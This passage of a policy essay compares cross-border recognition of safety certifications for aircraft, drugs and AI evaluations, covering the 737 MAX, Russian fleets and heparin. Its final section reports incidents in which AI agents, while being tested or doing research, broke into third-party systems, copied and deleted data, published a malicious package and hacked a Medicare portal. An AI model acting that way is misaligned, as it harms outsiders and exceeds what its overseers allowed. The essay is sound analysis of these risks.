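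For recreational craft, the regulators were willing, but the companies had little use for the agreement. American boat makers already had long-standing arrangements with European certifiers, and in 2012 the European Commission listed no American body as designated to certify boats under the annex. The annex stopped operating after Europe added noise and emissions rules that it did not cover.

Mutual recognition of electrical safety testing failed because of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Fifteen European countries nominated laboratories to test equipment against American rules, and many of the applications were not in English. OSHA rejected several as incomplete, insisted on visiting the laboratories and began charging a fee. The Europeans had reason to object to the visits, because the annex said OSHA would rely on European authorities for them.

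Europe had no good way to retaliate. It already let manufacturers declare for themselves that most electrical goods were safe, so suspending the annex would not have hurt American exporters. Nicolaidis and Shaffer found that no American group pressed for the annex. The American laboratories that OSHA had approved even stood to lose business to European ones.

The European Commission later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations too. OSHA refused after seeking public comments, and explained its decision in a notice (OSHA, 2010). Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system* quotes the agency's head calling the existing American system "reliable and cost-effective".

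Medical devices are stronger evidence that a regulator can block an agreement, because companies on both sides had something to gain. The FDA was unwilling to give up its own checks, even after two extra years of preparation. Baller found that, among companies already exporting, recognition agreements helped medical device makers a lot and telecoms companies hardly at all. If that is right, the failed medical device annex offered existing exporters more than the telecoms annex that worked.

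The working annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade that the agreement's supporters had expected. The European Commission concluded that a political agreement cannot guarantee results when an independent agency has to implement it. Five annexes are too few to prove a rule, but they show a fairly clear pattern in which commercial interest was enough to make an annex work only where regulators did not think a mistake would compromise their mission. In 2004 the two sides easily added a separate agreement on marine equipment, because both already followed the same international rules for the 49 types of product it covers.

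### The Gulfstream dispute

OSHA and the FDA could resist pressure from trade officials because those officials had no power to overrule them. In 2026 the pressure came from the American president, who directed it at a foreign regulator.

On 29 January Donald Trump threatened to decertify aircraft built in Canada and put a 50% tariff on them unless Canada certified four Gulfstream business jets. Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026) quotes him as saying that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally, and steadfastly refused" to approve them. Gulfstream, an American company, competes directly with Canada's Bombardier, whose biggest market for private jets is the United States. Trump may not have had the power to decertify the aircraft, since ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft* notes that the president has no direct legal mandate to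 do so.

Canada described the matter as unfinished certification work. Its transport department said it was working with the FAA and both manufacturers on a solution that protected "safety and regulatory integrity" while keeping both markets open, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). The transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said he does not interfere in certification, although he had been in contact with the manufacturers.

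Canada approved two older Gulfstream models in mid-February and the newest two, the G700 and G800, on 23 February. Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026) observed that the approvals let the White House claim a win. But the FAA's own certification of the G700 and G800, granted in 2024, was still conditional. Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to show that the jets work properly where ice may form in the fuel system, according to Associated Press' *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026).

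The last approval came only 25 days after the threat, which looks bad for Canada but does not prove that Canadian officials lowered their standards. They may have been close to finishing, and the FAA was also letting the jets fly while Gulfstream worked on the icing question. Settling the matter would require knowing what Canada was waiting for in January and whether it had received it by February. The threat has not ended Canadian scrutiny of American aircraft in general. In December 2026, more than ten months later, Canada was still doing its own review of the Boeing 737 MAX 10, which the FAA had approved in October.

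Giving Trump the approvals he wanted did not protect Bombardier for long. Trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed on 21 August, and on 7 September he threatened to ban the company's sales unless it built its aircraft in the United States. The Associated Press's *Trump threatens to ban Canada's Bombardier jets* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Their products aren't good enough!" But moving a factory across the border would not in itself make an aircraft safer, so his demand was about jobs and trade.

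Bombardier replied that it buys from about 2,800 American companies and that its wings come from Texas. A Republican senator from Kansas, where the company has more than 1,000 workers, took up its case with the administration. Reynolds (2026) reports in *A U.S. ban on Bombardier sales could ‘massively’ disrupt American aerospace* that every Bombardier aircraft has at least 40% American content, and that analysts said a ban would hurt the American aerospace industry too. Both countries have something to lose when they share supply chains like this.

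### The Airbus deliveries

China may have used the same kind of pressure on Europe, but the evidence for its motive is weaker in this case. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, confirmed a delay on 28 April, saying that an "administrative topic" had held up almost 20 aircraft for China in the first quarter and that the problem was over. According to Reuters, Airbus's finance chief said the aircraft were finished but "could not be delivered", and that they were the main reason the company's stock of undelivered goods had grown so much.

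Unnamed sources blamed the C919, the Chinese airliner that EASA is still reviewing, but neither executive did so publicly. Bloomberg's sources said the CAAC was signalling impatience with EASA by withholding the final approval that each jet needs to enter China. Reuters could not verify this at first, but its *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026) later cited two people familiar with the matter, who said China had "appeared" to be putting pressure on the European regulator.

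EASA responded that its work on the C919 was "progressing with the full cooperation" of the Chinese authorities and Comac, which neither confirms nor denies that China linked the jets to the C919's certification. If China did hold the jets back to influence EASA, it released them before EASA had finished its work, so it did not get a certificate in return. It may have wanted only a faster review, and nothing published shows whether it got one.

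### When reciprocity helps and when it harms

Few governments would pay for years of audits, translations and joint inspections without the promise of trade. Reciprocity also gives a country a reason to keep its own regulator rigorous, since its exporters could lose a foreign market if the regulator were careless. Mexico improved its aviation oversight under similar pressure, although the FAA was enforcing ICAO's standards and not a mutual agreement.

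The Gulfstream threat tied market access to Canada's approval of particular aircraft, whereas the FAA had asked whether Mexico's regulator was doing its job. A regulator can respond to doubts about its competence by hiring inspectors. If it is pressed to approve an aircraft, it can finish its review faster, but it can also drop a question it would otherwise have asked.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened, so a country that relies on Canadian certificates now has to wonder whether the G700's was partly a trade concession. That doubt makes the certificate weaker evidence of safety, even if the regulator did nothing wrong.

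Based on the evidence so far, I think reciprocity in aviation is still worth having, because the gains recur every year and open threats of this kind are rare.

John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told the Associated Press that decertifying aircraft for trade reasons would be unprecedented. If threats to do so became routine, the balance between safety and trade in mutual recognition could change quickly.

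### What could pay for trust in AI?

An aircraft maker needs foreign approval before it can sell abroad, so it will lobby its government for recognition. An AI company can usually sell its model online without any approval, so it has little reason to ask other countries to accept a British or American test.

If allied governments started requiring tests before release, mutual recognition would save developers time. A wait of a few weeks in each country could matter a lot to companies that replace their models every few months. Governments would also benefit, because skilled testers are scarce. One country's institute could test for hacking risks and another's for biological weapons risks, and each could use the other's results. Regulators would therefore have a reason to support recognition even in a country with no AI models to export.

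The trade bargain is much harder to apply to the United States and China. If neither wants the other's models in its economy, neither can offer access to its market as a reward or withdraw it as a punishment. Access to other countries' markets might provide the incentive instead. Malaysia Airlines' parent company prefers to wait for Western certification before buying China's C919 airliner, and a Malaysian bank might prefer a model that both American and Chinese testers had examined. Either government could then help its companies win customers abroad by cooperating, though it would also be helping its rival's companies.

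Some proposals would make access to AI chips the reward for certification. That much larger reward would give a government a stronger reason to pressure its testers.

The two governments could also exchange information. Each would benefit from learning early that a model can attack power grids or escape its developer's control, whichever country built it. Because neither would have to approve the other's product, their testers would be under less commercial pressure to report a good result. But each would still have reasons to hide what its most capable models can do, and it would risk little by hiding this because it would have no market to lose.

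## What makes recognition break down?

Trade threats such as the one over the Gulfstream jets have strained recognition between allies without ending it. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and Russia's invasion of Ukraine did more damage. The crashes, in 2018 and 2019, showed that the FAA had approved an unsafe airliner and that other authorities had accepted its approval. After the invasion in 2022, hundreds of airliners in Russia lost their internationally recognised certificates within weeks, although no regulator had found a new fault in them.

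### How the 737 MAX passed

In June 2012 Boeing applied to certify a new version of its 1960s-era 737 with larger engines. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose pitched up too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the aircraft met the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

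In June 2019 the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's, to examine how the flight controls had won approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) identifies one cause as the rule for new versions of old aircraft, which focuses review on the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not alter it, so the process gave nobody a clear reason to study what a faulty sensor would do to MCAS.

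Boeing first designed the MCAS software for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after test flights showed that the plane behaved poorly near a stall. Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to match. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the information was scattered across many documents and reached groups that did not work together. In early 2016 Boeing removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, which left the FAA board that judged training needs without full information about it.

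The safety case depended on Boeing's optimistic assumption that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. But a single activation could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds. CBS News, reporting on a congressional inquiry, describes a 2012 Boeing simulator test in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about this result, and FAA rules did not require it to.

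The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. At the start it let a Boeing unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, and it handed over more as the project went on. It initially kept the job of checking the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated that to Boeing too. The Boeing unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover every Boeing airliner programme.

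The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it, and that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were making findings for the FAA. It did not condemn delegation, which most aviation authorities use.

### What Europe saw

EASA validated the aircraft in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its engineers concentrated on the new features they knew about, such as the engine installation, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. They did not examine MCAS closely because nobody had adequately flagged it to them as new or critical.

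Validation makes this kind of failure likely, because the second authority relies heavily on the manufacturer and the first authority to identify what is new or sensitive. If the first authority misunderstands a system, the second will usually overlook it too. Members of the House Transportation Committee later asked the FAA what it had done about Boeing's efforts to downplay MCAS to American and foreign regulators.

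Missing information only partly explains why EASA approved the aircraft. Its original review had covered the wiring rules and how crews deal with false airspeed readings, but after the crashes it found problems in both areas. Some wires to the stabiliser ran too close together, so a single damaged bundle could have set the stabiliser moving, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do. In January 2021 EASA's head, Patrick Ky, admitted that the agency had been "not doing enough" to assess American aircraft independently, as Travel Weekly reported.

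### The other authorities stop waiting

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency order on what pilots should do if the stabiliser moved by itself. EASA adopted it the same day. Four months later, after the Ethiopian crash, foreign authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX while the FAA still allowed it to fly.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
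| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

Aviation authorities normally follow the lead of the country that designed the aircraft, but *Europe Says 737 Max Won’t Fly Until Its Design Review Complete* (Katz, 2019) reported that EASA had broken this convention. The convention is practical because the country of design takes part in crash investigations and learns the details early, but treaty rules stop it from sharing most of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that other countries therefore have to trust it to act in their interest. In March 2019, those countries decided that the two 737 Max crashes were similar enough to justify acting alone.

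China's delay is harder to interpret. Its regulator accepted the modified Boeing 737 MAX design in December 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023. The pandemic had cut demand for flights, and relations with the United States were poor, so the extra year is probably weak evidence of what Chinese engineers thought of the aircraft.

### Europe's own review

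EASA told the FAA on 1 April 2019 what it intended to check, and later summarised its position in four conditions: EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself instead of leaving them to the FAA, it would complete a wider review of its own, the causes of both crashes had to be sufficiently clear, and crews had to be adequately trained. In September 2019, Ky predicted that other authorities would also want "a second opinion" on the FAA's decision, adding, "It was not like this a year ago" (AIN, 2019).

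About 20 experts worked on the review for some 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They drew up 70 test points for the simulator and for flight, covering normal and abnormal operation, and planned a full week of test flights. They re-examined MCAS from first principles, then reviewed the autopilot, the warning systems and the wiring. EASA found that the aircraft stays stable without MCAS, which Boeing needed mainly to meet the rules on handling near a stall. It also concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's development of MCAS were "not an isolated case".

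After its own review, EASA required the same physical changes to the aircraft as the FAA. The main differences were that EASA's order expressly let pilots silence a false stall warning and temporarily banned the autopilot from certain high-precision approaches. The second review was still worthwhile, because EASA's questions about wiring led to one of the changes, and the Americans could not be sure in advance that an outsider would find so little to add. EASA also got Boeing to promise a better system for detecting bad sensor readings, first on the 737 MAX 10 and then on aircraft already in service. Boeing (2026) lists an enhanced system of this kind among the safety features of the MAX 10, which the FAA certified in October.

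Even this independent review relied on other authorities in places. The pandemic limited access to Boeing's engineering simulator, so for one type of failure EASA based its assessment partly on tests by its American, Canadian and Brazilian counterparts, and put off finishing its own.

### Did the closer checking last?

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, gives the FAA a say over which company employees may act for it, and protects those employees from interference. It also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system. In 2022 Congress exempted the two MAX models still awaiting certification, provided that Boeing made other safety improvements. Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*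 (2026) reported that the law's requirements had significantly prolonged certification of the MAX 7, the smaller of the two, which the FAA approved on 3 August 2026.

Ky told members of the European Parliament in January 2021 that EASA had been reducing its involvement in American projects but had now "stopped this trend" (Aviation Today, 2021). Air Freight News' *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets* adds that the closer scrutiny would extend to Canadian and Brazilian designs. According to AIN, two American congressmen complained to the transportation secretary that EASA was abandoning its reliance on the FAA, and the FAA's head said his agency was watching closely.

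Neither EASA nor the FAA seems to have published a figure for how much EASA's share of the work grew, so the best evidence is indirect. Flottau and Broderick report in *Ky* that EASA questioned the certification of Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X, until the two authorities and Boeing agreed on a plan. The plan to streamline validation of large airliners also missed its target date and has no new one.

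But neither side used its right to suspend the agreement, and both kept extending it where the risk was low. In November 2020, the month that the FAA cleared the MAX and EASA proposed to do so, their joint board extended the limits on validation work to all Basic design changes. The crashes made Europe more careful about new Boeing airliners, but gave it no reason to re-examine every minor American part, such as a seat bracket.

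Relations have since improved. In 2024 EASA proposed that it and the FAA observe each other's safety audits, including those of Airbus and Boeing, but not audit jointly (Aviación al Día, 2024). The programme for their 2025 conference mentions a roadmap "towards more acceptance of each other's system" (EASA, 2025). In 2026, before the FAA had certified the last two MAX models, a senior FAA official said he expected EASA to validate them at the same time or very soon afterwards. He wanted "a comfort level between our two authorities" first, according to Euronext. This suggests that EASA now has some influence before the FAA decides, although its formal role is still to review the FAA's decision.

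The FAA has also begun to trust Boeing again. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). The FAA had taken over that job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates concern whether each aircraft matches the approved design, so the decision does not put Boeing back in charge of judging a system like MCAS.

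### How Russia's airliners lost their certificates

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian airlines flew more than 700 aircraft registered in Bermuda, a British territory. Foreign leasing companies owned hundreds of them. Bermuda oversaw the airworthiness of the aircraft even though they were based in Russia, under an arrangement that the Chicago Convention allows. The arrangement broke down soon after the invasion.

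| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 February | The EU bans the supply of aircraft, parts and technical support, and gives leasing companies until 28 March to end their leases |
| 8 March | Russia advises its airlines to suspend international flights with foreign-registered leased aircraft |
| 12 March | Bermuda suspends the certificates of airworthiness |
| 14 March | Russia enacts a law that lets airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register |
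| March | EASA suspends the type certificates it had issued for Russian designs, including the Superjet |
| 21 April | The FAA lowers Russia to Category 2 |
| Later in the year | ICAO publishes a significant safety concern about Russia |

The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's legal notice *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (2022) explains why a certificate can become meaningless even if the aircraft has not changed. It describes how sanctions had cut the authority's links to the fleet flown by Russian airlines. Airbus and Boeing could no longer send the airlines current safety instructions, European repair companies could do only limited work, and Western suppliers could not sell them parts. The sanctions also prevented Bermuda from carrying out its inspections, and the British government was advising against travel to Russia anyway. Some aircraft were still flying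 after their leases had ended, even though their approved maintenance arrangements had ended with the leases.

The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority suspended the certificates because it was "unable to confidently approve these aircraft as being airworthy", according to its *International Sanctions Press Statement* (2022). The notice does not identify a defect in any particular aircraft. For aircraft already in the air, the suspension took effect on landing. Bermuda was giving up most of its business, because the suspended aircraft made up most of its register, which AIN's *Bermuda Suspends Russian Airlines’ Airworthiness Certificates* (2022) puts at just over 900 aircraft.

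Russia responded by issuing its own certificates. This let the airlines keep flying within Russia, but many aircraft were now on two registers, which the Chicago Convention forbids. The move also left no authority with access to both the aircraft and their manufacturers. Russian inspectors could examine a Boeing in Moscow but couldn't get Boeing's help, and Bermuda's inspectors could do neither. The FAA's downgrade had little immediate effect, because the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines.

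EASA suspended the Russian type certificates because, after the war in Ukraine began, Europe could no longer count on the manufacturers and their home authority to report failures and correct dangers. The war had not revealed a flaw in the design of the Superjet, one of the aircraft affected.

### More than four years without support

Russia's airlines survived, though many people had expected them to collapse. They bought parts through intermediaries in third countries and took others from grounded aircraft. American prosecutors have caught some of the suppliers, including two men in Kansas who had exported aircraft electronics. *Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025), which is mainly about the air force, found that Russia had kept its aircraft flying despite persistent trouble getting electronics and machine tools.

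By the summer of 2026, Russia's 11 largest airlines, which carry more than 90% of its passengers, had 130 of their 673 aircraft out of service, according to HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). That is about 19%, roughly double the normal rate. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that the state-controlled Aeroflot group kept most of its aircraft flying, while nearly 30% of the other airlines' aircraft were idle. At S7, the largest private airline, the figure was about 32%, mostly because of engine trouble on newer Airbus jets. Airlines elsewhere have had engine trouble on those jets too, but they can send the engines back to the manufacturer.

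These figures measure how many aircraft are available, not how safe they are. An airline that parks a jet because it cannot get a certified part is behaving responsibly. Aircraft that keep flying with parts of unknown origin may be more worrying, and we cannot tell how many there are from the number of idle aircraft.

Accident records don't settle the matter either. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines Airbus came down in a Siberian field after a hydraulic fault, and everyone survived. An Antonov An-24 crash killed 48 people in July 2025, but a shortage of Boeing and Airbus parts cannot explain it because the aircraft was Soviet-built and dated from the 1970s. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a worldwide rate of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so a few years without one don't prove much. Smaller incidents are more common, but counts of them depend on what airlines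 report and what the Russian authorities publish.

The leasing companies have recovered some of their money. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that their war-risk insurers had to pay for aircraft stuck in Russia, and it awarded about $1 billion to AerCap, the largest of the companies. The court attributed the loss to the Russian government's ban on exporting the aircraft, not to any mechanical fault. Some owners also settled with Russian insurers and gave up their aircraft. AerCap received $645 million this way in 2023 for 17 jets that Aeroflot had been leasing. After such a settlement, the former owner can no longer have a jet seized at a foreign airport, but the jet still lacks the missing maintenance records and the manufacturer's support.

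Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt continued to accept Western-built jets from Russian airlines after 2022, and ICAO's concern did not oblige them to stop. China was apparently unwilling to have aircraft with disputed papers over its cities, although it was friendly with Russia and willing to buy its oil. The Russian news outlet RBC reported in May 2022 that China had closed its airspace to Western-built jets registered in two countries.

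Russia has tried to get support restored. In 2025 it raised direct flights in talks with the United States and asked ICAO's member states to ease the restrictions on parts, arguing that they endangered passengers. In September 2025 the United States lifted its sanctions on Belavia, the national airline of neighbouring Belarus, which showed that a political deal could reopen the supply of parts. Russia still had no such deal by October 2026, when it was asking Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance after Ethiopia had refused, according to Tescan's *Rusia a cerut unei mici țări asiatice să-i închirieze avioane* (2026). Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) points out that Vietnam could supply only Airbus or Boeing jets, and that doing so would expose Vietnamese airlines to sanctions as well. The next month Euronews' *Russia plans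 ticket fee to bankroll struggling aircraft industry* (2026) reported a plan to charge passengers a fee to help pay for Russian-built replacements.

### Why one breakdown healed and the other did not

Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX was by far the worse failure of judgement. The FAA approved a design that killed 346 people, and the foreign authorities that relied on its approval missed the fault. Yet the United States and Europe responded to the distrust by exchanging more information, and recognition between them recovered because EASA could ask for Boeing's safety analyses, audit its suppliers, fly the aircraft and decide for itself.

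In the Russian case, recognition broke down after governments cut off the information it depended on. A certificate of airworthiness is good only while someone keeps sending safety warnings, supplying traceable parts and letting inspectors in. Even if Bermuda had trusted Russian mechanics completely, it would still have had to suspend the certificates, because it could not check that the aircraft were airworthy. A technical concession by Russia could not have saved recognition in 2022, because the sanctions were meant to cause economic harm and exempting aircraft parts would have weakened them.

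Recognition is also harder to restore after a political break. EASA could go back to Boeing's records from 2012 and find where the analysis had gone wrong. If sanctions on Russia ended tomorrow, engineers would have to reconstruct the records of more than four years of repairs on each aircraft, and they may have to replace parts whose papers are missing or forged. Recognition would probably come back one aircraft at a time, and the work on older jets could cost more than the jets are worth.

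AI evaluations also depend on continued access. A developer can change a model after a test, much as Boeing extended MCAS, and users may find ways around its safeguards that the testers never tried. A foreign government that had lost contact with the developer might not learn of either. But software does not wear out, so a country with its own unaltered copy of a model could keep testing it without the developer's help, whereas a Russian airline cannot maintain an Airbus engine without new parts.

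## Who is harmed when a safety verdict is too lax?

A government that doubts a foreign safety approval can refuse to let the product in. How well this protects its people depends on where the product would cause harm. A contaminated drug harms the patients who take it, so a country that stops it at the border avoids nearly all the harm. Refusing to import an aircraft protects people less completely. Refusing an AI model may also leave people exposed, since in 2026 AI models broke into computer systems whose owners had never bought or used the models.

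### Heparin from China

Doctors use heparin to prevent blood clots during heart surgery and kidney dialysis. Much of the American supply starts in Chinese villages, where small workshops extract crude heparin from pig intestines. In January 2008, American health officials began receiving reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) reports that by mid-March the FDA had traced the problem to oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a heparin-like chemical that manufacturers can make from a cheap arthritis remedy. The FDA's investigators believed that Chinese producers of crude heparin had added the chemical to cut costs.

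Nobody knows how many people the contaminated heparin killed. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* puts the toll at 81, while *Heparin Mimetics* mentions 246 deaths that it may have caused. The FDA examined 94 reports of deaths and judged that heparin had probably caused three of them. Even in those three cases, it could not tell whether the heparin was contaminated, because the reports did not give batch numbers. Many of the patients were also already very ill. The rise in adverse event reports is clearer evidence of harm. The FDA received reports of 176 events that took place in February 2008, compared with 13 from February 2007.

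The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter, one of the two main American sellers of heparin. According to PharmTech, the FDA should have inspected it in 2004, when Baxter added the plant as a supplier, but misidentified the facility. In the 20 months before the crisis, the FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firms. GAO (2011) reports that the FDA inspected only 8% of foreign drug plants in fiscal year 2007.

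An inspection might not have caught the contamination, though, because it probably happened further up the supply chain. The standard laboratory test would also have missed it, even if American officials had repeated the test at the border. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the test measured how well a sample prevented clotting, on the assumption that an impure sample would be weaker. The contaminant also prevented clotting, so contaminated samples passed.

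Border checks became useful once the FDA had a better test. From mid-March 2008, it tested imported heparin ingredients on arrival unless the American buyer had agreed to test them. By the end of June 2010, it had collected 141 samples of imported heparin, three of which were contaminated. It also put seven establishments on a list that let it detain their heparin without examining it, and they appeared to stop shipping to the United States.

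The FDA could do all this without China's help. Chinese officials refused to let the agency conduct a criminal investigation and denied that the contamination had happened in China. Nelson (2008) told a congressional hearing that contaminated heparin from about 12 Chinese sources had reached 11 countries. Each of those countries could protect its own patients by keeping the contaminated batches out, whatever China admitted.

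Blocking a medicine can also hurt patients. Baxter supplied about half of the American heparin market, so the FDA had it postpone a wider recall for three weeks, until the other main seller could meet demand. In the meantime, doctors had to use the lowest dose they could and watch for reactions. A ban on all Chinese heparin would have caused a much worse shortage, since more than half of the world's finished heparin was made from Chinese materials.

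### Cough syrup in The Gambia

On 26 July 2022, a kidney specialist at The Gambia's only teaching hospital warned the health ministry about a cluster of young children with kidney failure. By 29 September, the ministry had counted 78 suspected cases and 66 deaths, according to *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023). Three quarters of the children were under two. NewsDay later reported at least 70 deaths.

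Laboratory tests found two toxic chemicals, diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, in four syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals. All four had entered The Gambia on 21 June, so refusing that consignment would have prevented most or all of the deaths. The health ministry suspended imports from Maiden on 4 October, 15 weeks after the syrups arrived, and sent people from house to house to collect what was left.

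Unlike the heparin contaminant, diethylene glycol was a familiar danger. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* lists at least 15 major poisoning outbreaks since 1937. Manufacturers sometimes use it in place of a more expensive solvent, so laboratories knew what to look for. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is usually resources, because poor countries may lack the staff and money to test imports. They add that exported medicines sometimes face weaker rules than those sold domestically.

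The Gambia outsourced the testing of Indian medicines to a private company, Quntrol, which was to inspect and sample every shipment before it left India. Goods shipped from 1 July 2023 needed the company's certificate to clear customs, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Gambia Mandates Pre-shipment Quality Testing for All Medicines Exported from India*. A ban on Indian medicines would have been hard to sustain, because India supplies nearly half of the medicines used in Africa.

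India's health ministry denied that the country's syrups had caused the deaths and told WHO that the allegation had damaged the industry's image, RAPS reported. Even so, India required laboratory tests of cough syrups before export from June 2023. Its exporters could lose customers even if the government never accepted blame.

### Passengers on other countries' airlines

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 189 people in Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia. The US regulator, the FAA, had approved the design without understanding the software that brought the aircraft down, but few of the victims were American.

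If Indonesia had refused to accept the MAX design, Lion Air could not have put the aircraft on the Indonesian register, and its passengers would have been safe from this fault at home, though not abroad. Eighteen Canadians died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, and keeping the MAX off Canada's register would not have saved any of them. Kenya could have banned the aircraft from its airspace, as many states did after the second crash, but that would have protected only people flying to, from or over Kenya.

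Refusing to recognize another country's approval works less well for aircraft than for medicines, because people travel on foreign airlines. But it still protects most people who fly mainly with their own country's airlines.

### AI harm without an import

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. All four happened during the kind of hacking exercise the company runs before releasing a model. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

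| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software |
| Internal research model | Broke into third-party accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |

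Fifteen systems installed Mythos 5's package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anyone in the world can install software from PyPI, so the victims could be harmed whether or not their governments had allowed Claude to be sold.

A similar incident occurred in Australia on 19 June 2026. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. An Australian ban on all OpenAI products would not have made the portal any less exposed.

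The Australian government also depended on OpenAI to learn of the breach. The company had documented it by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed another case, in which agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it.

Drug trials and test flights can also hurt people before a product is approved, but those at risk are mostly consenting patients or trained crew, and companies usually need official permission to begin. Nobody asked the owners of the systems that Claude broke into, and Anthropic needed no foreign government's permission to run the exercises.

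A second country's tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. If ten governments each ran such a test, there would be ten chances for something to go wrong. That risk is a reason for governments to accept one well-run test instead of repeating it. It has no counterpart in drug factory inspections, where a duplicate visit mostly wastes time.

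The damage in these incidents was real but limited. The models stole data, deleted records and entered private systems, but Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it did. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Forecasts of AI catastrophe concern much worse events, such as a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon or escapes human control. None of those has happened, and four botched exercises are too little evidence to estimate how likely they are. The exercises do show that a model can do harm abroad before any regulator has a product to approve.

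### When is a second test worth paying for?

A simple formula shows how much depends on whether a border can stop the harm. Suppose that re-testing a foreign product costs *c*. The re-test has a probability *p* of catching an error that the foreign assessor missed, and that error would do harm worth *L* in the importing country. Refusing entry would prevent a share *s* of that harm. The re-test is then worth its cost if

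*s* × *p* × *L* > *c*

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let *c* be $10 million, *p* 1% and *L* $5,000 million.

- If refusing entry prevents all the harm (*s* = 1), the re-test is worth 1 × 0.01 × 5,000 = $50 million, five times its cost.
- If refusing entry prevents a tenth of the harm (*s* = 0.1), the same re-test is worth $5 million, half its cost.

The break-even point is *s* = 0.2. Contaminated heparin had an *s* close to 1, but before March 2008 the standard test gave a *p* close to zero, so repeating it would have wasted money. For the agent that entered the Medicare portal, *s* was zero.

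When *s* is low, better information about a foreign model helps little unless it changes what happens abroad. Suppose that *s* is 0.1, but the re-test result has a 30% chance of persuading the foreign government to stop the model, which would prevent the other 90% of the harm. The expected share prevented rises to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37, and the re-test is worth $18.5 million. Most of that value comes from the chance of persuading the foreign government. The importing state could also use a warning to strengthen its own defences, for example by fixing weak points in its public websites.

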